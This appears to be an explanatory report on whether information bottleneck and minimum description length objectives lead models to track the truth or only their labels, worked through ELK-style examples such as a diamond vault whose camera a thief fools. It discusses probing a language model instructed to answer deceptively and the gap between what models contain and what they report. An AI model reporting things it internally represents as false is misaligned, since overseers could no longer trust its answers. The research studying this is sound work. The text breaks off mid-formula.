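# Do information bottleneck objectives favor truthful or merely compressed representations?

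## Two kinds of compression and what "truthful" means here

Machine-learning models turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into internal numbers and compute a prediction from them. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match a set of target answers. Some training objectives also penalise information. The information bottleneck penalises what the internal numbers retain about the input, while the minimum description length principle penalises the length of the model itself, written out in bits. Both penalties are usually used because they discourage a model from memorising accidents in its data. They have also led to the more ambitious idea that the features with the smallest penalty will tend to be the ones that track how the world is, because the facts describe the data most compactly.

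### Four variables and a weather report

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If the question is whether the wind is blowing, the world state, W, is whether there is actually wind outside the station. The input, X, is the report. The supervision signal, Y, is the answer key the developers use to grade the model. The representation, T, is the set of numbers the model computes from the report on the way to its answer.

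The four usually change together, but a broken instrument can separate them. In one version of the example, the wind gauge jams and every report reads "no wind". If the developers take their answer key from the report, Y is "no wind" even in a gale, and a T that copies the reading predicts Y perfectly. If they take the key from a second station, as Friedl and colleagues suppose, Y follows the real wind. A good T must then discount the jammed gauge and rely on the other readings, or on how often it is windy. The best T differs between the two cases because Y differs, even though W is the same.

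The developers have no answer key for some facts. Sunshine affects the temperature reading, but no instrument at the station measures sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it. Their feedback can depend only on what they observe.

### Bits

Both objectives are measured in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits per outcome that the best possible code needs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads four times in five has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, because its tosses are partly predictable. Grünwald makes the same comparison in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, using sequences of 10,000 binary digits. With overwhelming probability, no program can shorten the record of a fair coin, but a record with four times as many 0s as 1s can be compressed. At 0.72 bits per digit,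 it would take roughly 7,200 bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y before learning X minus the uncertainty afterwards. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result, getting it wrong at random one time in five. The call reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, so it carries 0.28 bits about the coin. The call would carry the full bit if the friend were always right, but also if the friend were always wrong, since a listener could simply reverse it. Because mutual information measures dependence, not agreement, a variable can hold all the information about a fact even when it always indicates the opposite.

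### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing the representation that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

I(X;T) is the number of bits that T keeps about the input, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it supplies about the supervision signal. The objective favors a low I(X;T) and a high I(T;Y). The number β sets the trade-off between them, so that one more bit about Y offsets β more bits about the input. At β = 0 the best representation maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the best representation keeps finer and finer detail.

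T depends on Y only through X, so T can never hold more information about Y than X does, as the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains. The same limit applies to W. If the report doesn't determine the wind, no amount of training on that report will produce a T that does.

A second consequence is that storing information in T cannot improve the objective when β is 1 or less, because every bit T holds about Y is also a bit about X. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) found that the threshold for learning can be well above 1. They trained models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping a random 20% of the labels, then scored them against the correct labels. Accuracy was no better than guessing below β = 3.25 and rose sharply above it. T came to track W even though a fifth of the Y labels were wrong, but the errors were random,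 and the digit was still the best available predictor of the corrupted label.

The formula itself does not favor the digit over other features. Tishby and colleagues say explicitly that the choice of Y determines which features are relevant. If Y is a transcript, the relevant part of a speech recording is the words, but if Y is the speaker's identity, it is the voice. A representation built for one purpose may discard most of the information needed for the other, and neither is more accurate about the recording.

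### The description-length objective

The minimum description length principle treats learning as a problem of sending a message. A sender must convey the data exactly, and may do so by first sending a model and then sending whatever the model fails to predict. The best model is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L is a length in bits. The second length is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this to supervised learning, where the receiver already has the inputs and the message need contain only the labels. A label to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit. A label to which it gave 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, and if the other label turns up instead, the cost is 6.6 bits. A complicated model is worth sending only if it saves more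 on the labels than it costs to describe.

Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line is short to describe but leaves large errors to encode. A curve that bends through every point leaves no errors but needs as many coefficients as there are points, and usually predicts new points badly. The combined length of the curve's description and the encoded errors is smallest for a curve somewhere between these two.

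Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. According to Grünwald, the main influences were Kolmogorov's work of the 1960s, which measured the complexity of a sequence by the shortest program that prints it, and Akaike's 1973 criterion for choosing between statistical models. Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method in 1968. The bottleneck came two decades after Rissanen's first paper, from another branch of coding theory. Rate distortion theory, which goes back to Shannon, describes how far one can compress a signal for a tolerable amount of distortion, but the user must define distortion. Tishby and colleagues objected that an arbitrary definition amounts to an arbitrary selection of features, and replaced it with a second variable, Y.

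### Why the two charges differ

The bottleneck penalizes the information T keeps about each input, while description length penalizes the length of the model's own description, so a model can have a small penalty under one and a large penalty under the other. Suppose a model stores a table of 1,000 training photographs, each with a yes-or-no label, and T is the label it looks up. T holds at most one bit per photograph, so the bottleneck penalty is very small, but the description length is large because it includes the whole table. A model that copies its input unchanged has a short description, since the instruction "copy" takes only a few bits to write down, but its bottleneck penalty is large because T keeps everything about the input.

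The lookup table resembles a real problem in the theory. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, discuss a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues in which a model overfits severely despite a small I(X;T), because penalizing I(X;T) does not limit the encoder, the part of the model that computes T from X. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues therefore add a second quantity to their own guarantee about performance on new data, the information that the trained encoder carries about its training set. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, showed that the expected description length of the model's parameters is an upper bound on this second quantity. They conclude that a model with a short description is also compressed in the updated bottleneck sense. That seems right for the encoder's complexity,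 but the other term, the information T keeps about each input, can still be arbitrarily large, as the copying model shows.

Research on the inner workings of neural networks has a similar division. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), some methods are designed to find short descriptions of a network's activations and others to find short descriptions of the parameters it uses, but neither is the same as a short description of the computation. The word "compressed" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what is being compressed.

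### Containing, relying on and reporting the truth

A representation T is "truthful" here if an observer could recover W from it. T can meet this definition even if the model doesn't rely on W for its prediction or report W when asked.

Researchers usually test whether a model's internal state contains a fact by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the fact from that state. A successful probe does not show that the model relies on the fact. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, though deleting that unit would not change the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same effect in models trained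 on synthetic tasks, where probes could extract, with high accuracy, properties that the task did not require.

In a larger model the separation is partial. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's internal state into thousands of features and ranked them in two ways, by how strongly the probe weights them and by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features on both lists flipped the model's True or False answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

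A bottleneck penalty tends to narrow this gap between what the representation contains and what the prediction relies on. In the three-number network, dropping the two idle units would lower I(X;T) without making the prediction worse, so the objective favours dropping them. But the penalty narrows the gap by removing information that isn't needed to predict Y, which can include facts about the world.

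Reporting can fail even when T contains the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half the conclusions were valid. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of this knowledge was also available in the model's output, since its relative preference for YES over NO ranked the conclusions with a score of 0.89. But that preference was above the cut-off in every case, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents a more persistent failure, in which a model ranks the right answer to a factual question above every wrong candidate but never produces it in 1,000 attempts.

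*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical result that looks more dramatic than either. The gap it shows between content and report is probably real, but smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The model flagged 65 of 144 dangerous cases (45%), while a probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98. These figures are not on the same scale, because the probe's score measures how well it ranks cases and the detection rate depends on a cut-off. The probe's task was also easier than it sounds. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 0.83.

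### The hope and the worry

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses description length to explain why compression might favour truth. In a body of text that solves each of many mathematical problems twice, once correctly and once with a random mistake, one set of rules generates all the correct answers. The mistakes follow no rule, so a model can reproduce them only by storing each one separately. The truth therefore has a shorter description, and an objective that penalises length should favour it. Krestnikov treats this as a motivation for experiments, not an established mechanism. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider the related idea that a model that predicts events well must already represent what is happening, and that translating this representation into words may be the most natural way for it to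 answer questions. They find this plausible at first but then construct cases where it fails.

The bottleneck objective depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y. The description-length objective depends on the observed inputs and labels and on the code used for models. Neither objective includes W, so two worlds that produce the same reports and answer keys have the same optimal models, even if the wind differs between them. Any connection between T and W has to come through Y.

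That connection can fail even when every label is correct. In a set of bird photographs that Marty and colleagues discuss, water birds mostly appear against water. The background is easier to extract than the bird's anatomy and predicts the label well enough, so a penalty on complexity can favour it. The classifier then errs when a water bird stands on land. The connection can also fail when the labels are systematically wrong. Krestnikov points out that a consistent false rule may take no longer to describe than the true one, in which case compression gives no reason to prefer the true rule.

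Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so its simplicity also depends on the choice of code. Later versions of the principle remove much of this freedom for well-behaved families of statistical models. For neural networks, Marty and colleagues let the length depend on the learning algorithm, which may have all sorts of prior knowledge built in. Whether the truth is the simplest account of the data therefore depends partly on the learner.

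Rissanen held that there are only models and data, with no "true state of nature". Grünwald defends the preference for short descriptions as a good strategy for small samples, not as a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. He does keep one check, which is that a method should find the model that generated the data if that model is among the candidates and there are enough examples. But the data here are the labels, so if the developers grade against the jammed gauge, a method that passes this check will converge on a model in which the wind never blows.

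## What the information bottleneck keeps at its optimum

Tishby and colleagues derived the exact form of the representation T that minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y). In their solution, T depends on the input X only through the probability of each label Y given that input. A fact about the world that doesn't change those probabilities therefore has no effect on the optimal T.

### Deriving the solution

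The unknown is the encoder p(t|x), the probability that input x receives the value t. It may be random, so that the same input receives different values on different occasions. Two other quantities follow from the encoder and the joint distribution of X and Y. One is how often each value of T occurs,

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x),

and the other is what that value implies about the label,

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x) p(t|x) / p(t).

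Writing out the two mutual informations turns the objective into a sum over pairs of x and t. Each pair has weight p(x) p(t|x) and contributes

log [p(t|x) / p(t)] − β Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|t) / p(y)].

The first term is the penalty for using t for x, and the second is β times the information t supplies about the labels that x tends to receive. At a minimum of the objective, moving a little probability from one t to another for the same x cannot lower it. Such a move also changes p(t) and p(y|t), but these indirect effects cancel in the derivative, leaving only the expression above. That expression must therefore have the same value for every t with p(t|x) > 0.

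The last step rewrites the second term using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p || q) = Σ p log (p/q). This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. The sum over y equals KL(p(y|x) || p(y)) − KL(p(y|x) || p(y|t)). The first of these divergences doesn't depend on t, so it only adds a constant for each x. Solving for p(t|x) gives

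p(t|x) = p(t) exp[−β KL(p(y|x) || p(y|t))] / Z(x,β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithms are natural ones.

An input tends to receive the value of T whose implied label distribution is closest to its own. A larger β penalises a mismatch more heavily, while the factor p(t) favours values that are already common. Tishby and colleagues emphasise that they derived the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distortion, after choosing Y, rather than assuming it.

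The solution is circular, because p(t) and p(y|t) on the right depend on the encoder on the left. In practice, one starts with a guess and recomputes the three quantities in turn until they stop changing. As *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) notes, the equations are only a necessary condition for a minimum, and the iteration converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best one. For example, a constant T satisfies the equations at every β. To find the optimum, one has to compare the objective's value at different solutions.

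### Inputs with the same label probabilities

The right-hand side depends on x only through p(y|x), so two inputs with the same p(y|x) have the same p(t|x), however much they differ otherwise. If the wind is blowing in one case and not in the other, T does not reflect that difference.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves this by a simpler argument that also covers continuous variables. If an encoder distinguishes between inputs with the same p(y|x), it can be replaced with its average over those inputs. T then predicts Y exactly as well as before, but I(X;T) falls by the number of bits that encoded differences within the group. The replacement therefore improves the objective for any value of β.

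The same argument limits what a nearly optimal representation can retain. If the objective is within 0.1 bits of its minimum, T can hold at most 0.1 bits about differences within the groups, and therefore at most 0.1 bits about W beyond what p(y|x) already reveals.

Armstrong also applies the result to variables that are jointly Gaussian, where p(y|x) depends on x only through the best estimate of Y. If a weather station has a thousand instruments and the target is a single number, the optimal T encodes only the estimate of that number, with some noise, no matter how much the instruments reveal about the rest of the weather.

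The objective also doesn't favor W for being a simpler or more natural feature than its rivals. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) point out in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* that the standard objective is unaffected by transformations of X and Y. Scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same reversible way would make the contents unrecognisable to a person, but the optimal T would group the photographs exactly as before.

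### The minimal sufficient representation

As β increases, the objective penalizes even small mismatches between p(y|x) and p(y|t) more heavily. In the limit, inputs share a value of T only if they have the same p(y|x), and T is the minimal sufficient representation.

A representation T is sufficient if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning it keeps all the input's information about the label. The complete input is always sufficient, so a second condition, minimality, is needed. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a sufficient representation minimal if it has the lowest possible I(X;T). The older statistical definition, which *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) uses, requires that a minimal sufficient statistic be computable from any other sufficient statistic. When X has finitely many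 values, both definitions lead to the same procedure: group inputs with the same p(y|x) and record only which group an input belongs to.

A sufficient T usually keeps more than the predicted label. If one photograph shows a cat with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9, the best guess is "cat" for both, but T must still distinguish them. At a finite β, the optimum may blur this difference if the information it adds about the label doesn't justify the extra bits.

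*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) argues that for continuous inputs, minimising the bottleneck objective has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics. The exact equivalence does fail there, but Armstrong's later result preserves the part that matters for W, since an optimal T, where one exists, still cannot separate inputs with the same p(y|x). *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) states that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special families of distributions. That restriction seems to apply to fixed-size summaries of a growing sample. If we know the joint distribution of X and Y, we can always group the inputs by p(y|x).

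### A stolen diamond and a camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) often illustrates its work with a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the problem is to tell whether the diamond will actually stay in the vault or will only appear to because someone has tampered with the cameras. A version with three possible situations is small enough to solve exactly.

The diamond is safe with probability 1/2. Otherwise a thief has taken it, and the camera shows either an empty stand (probability 1/4) or a screen the thief put in front of it showing a picture of the diamond (probability 1/4). The input X includes enough other sensors to tell all three situations apart, so it carries 1.5 bits. The world state W is whether the diamond is safe or stolen, which is 1 bit. The labeller sees only the camera image and writes "safe" whenever it shows a diamond, whether real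 or on the screen. The label Y is therefore "safe" three times in four and has an entropy of 0.811 bits.

The candidates for T compare as follows, in bits:

| Representation | Cost, I(X;T) | About the label, I(T;Y) | About the diamond, I(T;W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = Y | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| T = W | 1 | 0.311 | 1 |
| T = X | 1.5 | 0.811 | 1 |

T = Y predicts the label perfectly but predicts poorly whether the diamond is there. When T is "stolen", the diamond is certainly gone. When T is "safe", which happens three times in four, there is a one-in-three chance that a picture has replaced the diamond. The remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so T provides 0.311 of the 1 bit needed to know.

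With T = W, the label is always "safe" if the diamond is there, but if it is gone, the label is equally likely to be "safe" or not, because half of the thefts involve a screen. The truthful representation therefore retains more information than T = Y but predicts the label less well. The objective is 0.811 − 0.811β for T = Y and 1 − 0.311β for T = W, a difference of 0.189 + 0.5β. Since lower is better, T = W does worse at every positive β, and the gap grows as β gives prediction more weight.

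When β is below 1, a constant T beats both T = Y and the complete input. When β is above 1, the optimum is T = Y. The complete input would preserve W, but it keeps 0.689 more bits than T = Y and predicts the label no better. Those bits are exactly the information about W lost in compressing X to Y, since T = Y leaves out only whether a "safe" picture is genuine.

Achille and Soatto prove a theorem that describes this loss, although they present it as an advantage. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, and show that a sufficient T can hold at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. Minimising I(X;T) therefore makes T insensitive to nuisances, which is useful when the nuisance is the lighting or angle of a photograph. But the definition refers only to Y, and the fake screen meets it. Given the label "safe", the picture is fake with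 probability 1/3, and we can represent this as the toss of a biased coin that is independent of the label. By the theorem, T can hold at most 0.689 bits about that coin when T = X, and none when T is the minimal representation.

In the vault example, Y is a function of X. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that in all such cases, T = Y is optimal at every β above 1, and varying β does not recover any representation between T = Y and a constant. Even if we fix the number of bits T may use, one of the best representations copies the label some of the time and is blank otherwise. These conclusions hold approximately when Y is only approximately a function of X.

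When Kolchinsky and colleagues compressed representations of handwritten digits beyond the label, they didn't recover any deeper structure. Under the standard objective, their network produced ten compact clusters, one for each digit, until the compression penalty became so strong that everything collapsed into a single cluster. Squaring the penalty produced intermediate numbers of clusters, but the groupings had no apparent meaning. One run with three clusters gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits together, while other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

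### A labeller who makes random mistakes

Now suppose the labeller goes into the vault and sees whether the diamond is there, but writes down the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. The label is "safe" with probability 0.8 when the diamond is safe and 0.2 when it is missing, whether the stand is visibly empty or there is a screen. There are now only two values of p(y|x), one for each value of W, so T = W is the minimal sufficient representation.

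Setting T = W still keeps 1 bit about the input and now provides 0.278 bits about the label, which is all the information the input contains about it. A T that records what the camera shows keeps 0.811 bits about the input but provides only 0.091 bits about the label. The thief's screen no longer affects the label, so T can now leave out whether there is a screen.

This labeller is right 80% of the time. The labeller at the camera is right 75% of the time, since the screen accounts for a quarter of all cases. Their accuracy is similar, but one produces a T that determines W and the other a T that loses most of it, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to whether T will be truthful.

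At a finite β, the optimum is a blurred version of W. Let δ be the probability that T has the wrong value. T then costs 1 − h(δ) bits and supplies 1 − h(0.2 + 0.6δ) bits about the label, where h is the entropy of a coin with the given probability of heads. These are Armstrong's formulas for a relevant bit with noisy labels. The general solution derived above becomes

log [(1 − δ)/δ] = 0.6β log [(0.8 − 0.6δ)/(0.2 + 0.6δ)].

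For β = 3, δ is about 0.23, so T is wrong slightly more often than the labeller. For β = 5, δ is about 0.02, and for β = 10 it is about 1 in 4,000. With a large enough β, T is far more accurate than the labels, because the label errors carry no information about the input and so T cannot encode them.

Below a certain β, the only solution is δ = 1/2, which makes T useless. This threshold is 1/0.36, or about 2.78. A formula from Wu and colleagues gives the same number for two equally common classes with 20% of labels flipped. The threshold in their experiment was somewhat higher, at 3.25, but the networks optimised an approximation to the objective.

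### Which errors change the grouping

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive how errors alter the label probabilities. Let q(x) be the probability that a perfect labeller would write "safe" for input x. Let a be the probability that the actual labeller changes a correct "safe" to "stolen", and b the probability of the opposite mistake. The actual label is then "safe" with probability

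(1 − a) q(x) + b (1 − q(x)) = b + (1 − a − b) q(x).

If a and b are the same for every input, this is a straight line in q(x). Inputs with equal probabilities still have equal probabilities after the errors, and inputs with different probabilities still have different ones, unless a + b = 1. In that case the line is flat and the labels carry no information about the input. A labeller who is wrong 80% of the time produces the same grouping as one who is wrong 20% of the time. The grouping also stays the same when the two error rates differ from each other, as when a labeller misses more thefts than they invent.

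If a and b depend on the input, groups can split or merge. Suppose labellers make mistakes on 10% of sharp pictures and 30% of blurred ones. The probability of "safe" now has four values, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so a sufficient T must record whether the picture was blurred as well as whether the diamond was there. This takes extra bits, but W is still recoverable. A merger is more serious, because inputs with different values of W then have the same label probabilities. The screen causes a merger because b is 1 whenever the screen is in place.

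So systematic errors change how inputs are grouped, but random errors don't. Real errors are often systematic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are naturally more likely to be mislabelled, so a constant error rate is an idealisation.

But a pattern in the errors is not enough to erase W. Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier is unchanged if every input's labels are wrong less than half the time, even if the error rate varies between inputs. The same condition preserves W when W has two values and the input determines it. Every safe case is then labelled "safe" with probability above one half, and every theft with probability below one half, so a safe case and a theft can never merge. W can disappear only if the labels for some inputs are wrong at least half the time, as they are for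 the fake screen and anything else that reliably fools the labeller.

All of this assumes that we know the joint distribution of X and Y, as Tishby and colleagues do in their derivation. In a finite sample, most inputs appear only once, so the sample alone doesn't show whether their labels are random errors.

### What would make W survive

Suppose the input determines W. Then the minimal sufficient representation preserves W if and only if any two inputs with different values of W also have different distributions p(y|x). The supervision signal y can be inaccurate as long as this condition holds.

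This has to hold for each input, not only on average. The labeller at the camera satisfies the weaker, average version, since they write "safe" every time the diamond is there and only half the time when it is gone. W is still lost, because the real diamond and the picture of it always get the same label.

Suppose this labeller now notices the screen one time in ten. The probability of "safe" is then 1 for the real diamond, 0.9 for the screen and 0 for the empty stand. These differ, so the minimal sufficient representation keeps all three situations apart, and W can be read from it without error, even though nine out of ten labels for the screen are still wrong. But this result is fragile. If the labeller also writes "stolen" one time in ten when the picture is of the real diamond, the probability of "safe" is 0.9 for both the real diamond and the screen, and the representation merges them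 again.

Separating the screen from the real diamond adds 0.689 bits to the representation, as before, but with the observant labeller it adds only 0.041 bits of information about the label. Keeping all three situations apart therefore scores better than merging these two only when β is above about 17. At lower values, the merged T scores better, even though it ignores the screen and the labels contain some evidence of it.

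Wu and colleagues found that, as β increases, learning begins with a group of inputs that is large, has confident labels, and has a label that is uncommon among the other inputs. In the full set of handwritten digits, this group consisted of easily recognised 1s. They suggest that other groups may separate later, at higher β. In the vault, the visible thefts have a distinctive and certain label, while the concealed ones have almost the same label probabilities as the real diamond. A bottleneck trained on the observant labeller's answers should therefore register visible thefts at a much lower β than concealed ones.

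## What the penalties used in real networks measure

The exact solution requires knowing the label probabilities p(y|x) for every possible input and summing over all the inputs. That is feasible for a vault with three possible situations, but not for photographs or text. Neural networks are therefore trained on quantities that are easier to compute, which don't always rank representations in the same order as I(X;T).

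### The variational bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the objective trainable by replacing two distributions that are too hard to compute. The first is p(t), which says how often each value of T occurs across all inputs. I(X;T) is the average over inputs of KL(p(t|x) || p(t)), so it depends on p(t). Alemi and colleagues put a fixed reference distribution r(t) in its place, usually a standard Gaussian. The effect of the swap is known exactly:

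average KL(p(t|x) || r(t)) = I(X;T) + KL(p(t) || r(t)).

The last term is never negative, so the new penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T). If the penalty is small, T keeps little information about the input.

The second distribution is p(y|t). A decoder q(y|t), which is another network that predicts the label from T, takes its place. The average of log q(y|t), plus the constant H(Y), is a lower bound on I(T;Y), and it is exact if the decoder's probabilities are right. Training then minimises the average over examples of

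KL(p(t|x) || r(t)) − β log q(y|t).

*Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) multiplies the prediction term by β, as this report does. Alemi and colleagues multiply the penalty instead, so their multiplier of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000 here.

The encoder has to be noisy, so for each input the network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of T, draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian, and sets T = μ + σε. Because ε doesn't depend on the network, ordinary gradient descent can adjust μ and σ. The penalty for each coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the coordinate is pure noise.

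This penalty also depends on how the values T stores are distributed. Suppose one coordinate records whether the diamond is in the vault, with a mean of +μ if it is and −μ if it isn't, each half the time. If μ is three times σ, the two cases hardly overlap and T holds just under 1 bit. But the smallest possible penalty at that separation is ½ log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits, because two narrow clusters are a poor match for a single Gaussian. With a Gaussian-distributed quantity, T could store 1.66 bits for the same penalty. So a standard Gaussian reference penalizes a yes-or-no fact more per bit than a graded one, regardless of whether either is true.

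Alemi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without the penalty. The best results came when the penalty was between about 10 and 100 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so the best network's representation probably held much more information than it needed, although the penalty is an upper bound and the true amount may be lower. The error rate rose sharply when β fell below about 100. In the exact theory, the threshold is β = 1 when the input determines the label, so a β calculated for the ideal objective may not suit a real network.

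### Entropy and variance as stand-ins

A simpler option is to penalise the entropy H(T). Kolchinsky and colleagues discuss this variant, which Strouse and Schwab proposed under the name deterministic information bottleneck. The two penalties differ by the noise in the encoder, since

H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T|X).

If the encoder computes a discrete T without noise, the last term is zero and the penalties are equal. Otherwise, the entropy penalty includes the noise as well as the information. The optimum therefore assigns each input to a single value of T.

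This changes the result for the labeller who makes random mistakes 20% of the time. Under the ordinary bottleneck, T starts to hold a little information about the diamond at β = 2.78. Under the entropy penalty, blurring T does not reduce the penalty, so T holds nothing about the diamond until β reaches 1/0.278, or about 3.6. Above that value, T holds W exactly.

Another method, the confidence penalty, appears to do the opposite by rewarding high entropy in the predicted label for each input. Both methods target parts of the same quantity, the information a prediction carries about the input. This is the entropy of predictions across all inputs minus their average entropy for a given input, so making predictions less varied overall or less certain individually can reduce it. But the confidence penalty discourages certainty whether the model has good evidence or has memorised a mistake. When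 Alemi and colleagues ran it on the digits, it gave 1.36% error, barely better than no penalty.

Variance takes even less computation to penalize, and some experiments on causal features use it. Variance limits information only when there is noise. If a unit's activity has variance v and the network then adds Gaussian noise of variance s, the unit transmits at most ½ log₂(1 + v/s) bits, and exactly that many if the activity is Gaussian. With s fixed, reducing the variance lowers this limit.

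In a network without noise, a variance penalty can shrink a unit's output without removing any information. A unit that is +1 when the diamond is safe and −1 when it is gone has variance 1 if the two cases are equally common. Dividing its output by 100 reduces the variance to 0.0001, but the output still distinguishes the two cases perfectly, and the next layer can multiply its weights by 100 to compensate. The penalty constrains what the unit represents only if something else, such as a limit on the later weights, prevents this rescaling.

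### Infinite information and a curve with a corner

Most networks add no noise when they run, which makes I(X;T) itself hard to interpret. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) explains that I(X;T) is generally infinite if the input is continuous and the network is deterministic. Arbitrarily fine differences in the activations can preserve arbitrarily fine differences in the input. An observer with unlimited precision could often recover the whole input from T, including W if the input determines it, so finding that T "contains" the truth is very weak evidence of what the network has learned.

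Researchers usually get a finite estimate by dividing the range of each activation into bins, but the estimate depends on the bins. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, point out that with fine enough bins every input gets its own value of T, so the estimate is the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 4,096 inputs that is 12 bits, whatever the network does. With m bins and d units, the estimate cannot exceed d log₂ m.

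A separate problem is that when the label is a function of the input, every β above 1 gives T = Y. This follows from the shape of the curve showing the largest achievable I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). The curve usually bends gradually, so each β selects a different point. For a deterministic label, the curve rises by one bit for each bit of I(X;T) until I(T;Y) reaches H(Y), then stays flat, so the corner is the best point for every β above 1.

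In the network that Kolchinsky and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, T held roughly 11.5 bits about each image without a compression penalty. Even a very small penalty reduced this to about 3.3 bits, the amount in the label, and it stayed there until the final collapse at a β of about 2.2.

### Do networks compress without a penalty?

For several years, the main controversy about the bottleneck concerned networks trained without an explicit penalty. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 artificial input patterns and estimated the information in each layer by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins. The layers first gained information about the label, then lost information about the input for most of the training. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates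 the network on small samples of data, and believed it was largely why the networks did not overfit.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result and then changed the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more activations end up in the outermost bins, and the estimated information falls. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, they saw no compression phase. Their tanh networks also compressed when each update used the whole dataset, which removes the supposed cause of compression. Some networks that compressed overfitted, and some that didn't compress performed well on new data.

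Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly. Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the estimation to each network and found compression even without activations that flatten out, though the amount varied greatly with the starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Lorenzen and colleagues computed the information exactly by training networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values. The output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last one did with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Some networks therefore compress unaided, but this isn't a general property of training.

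Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. The total information about the input showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. A network can evidently discard information that doesn't help to predict Y without a penalty for keeping it, and a measurement of total information would miss this.

Kawaguchi and colleagues later put the connection with generalisation on firmer ground. They proved that the gap between a network's error on its training data and on new data is bounded by a quantity that grows roughly as

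√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training set)) / n],

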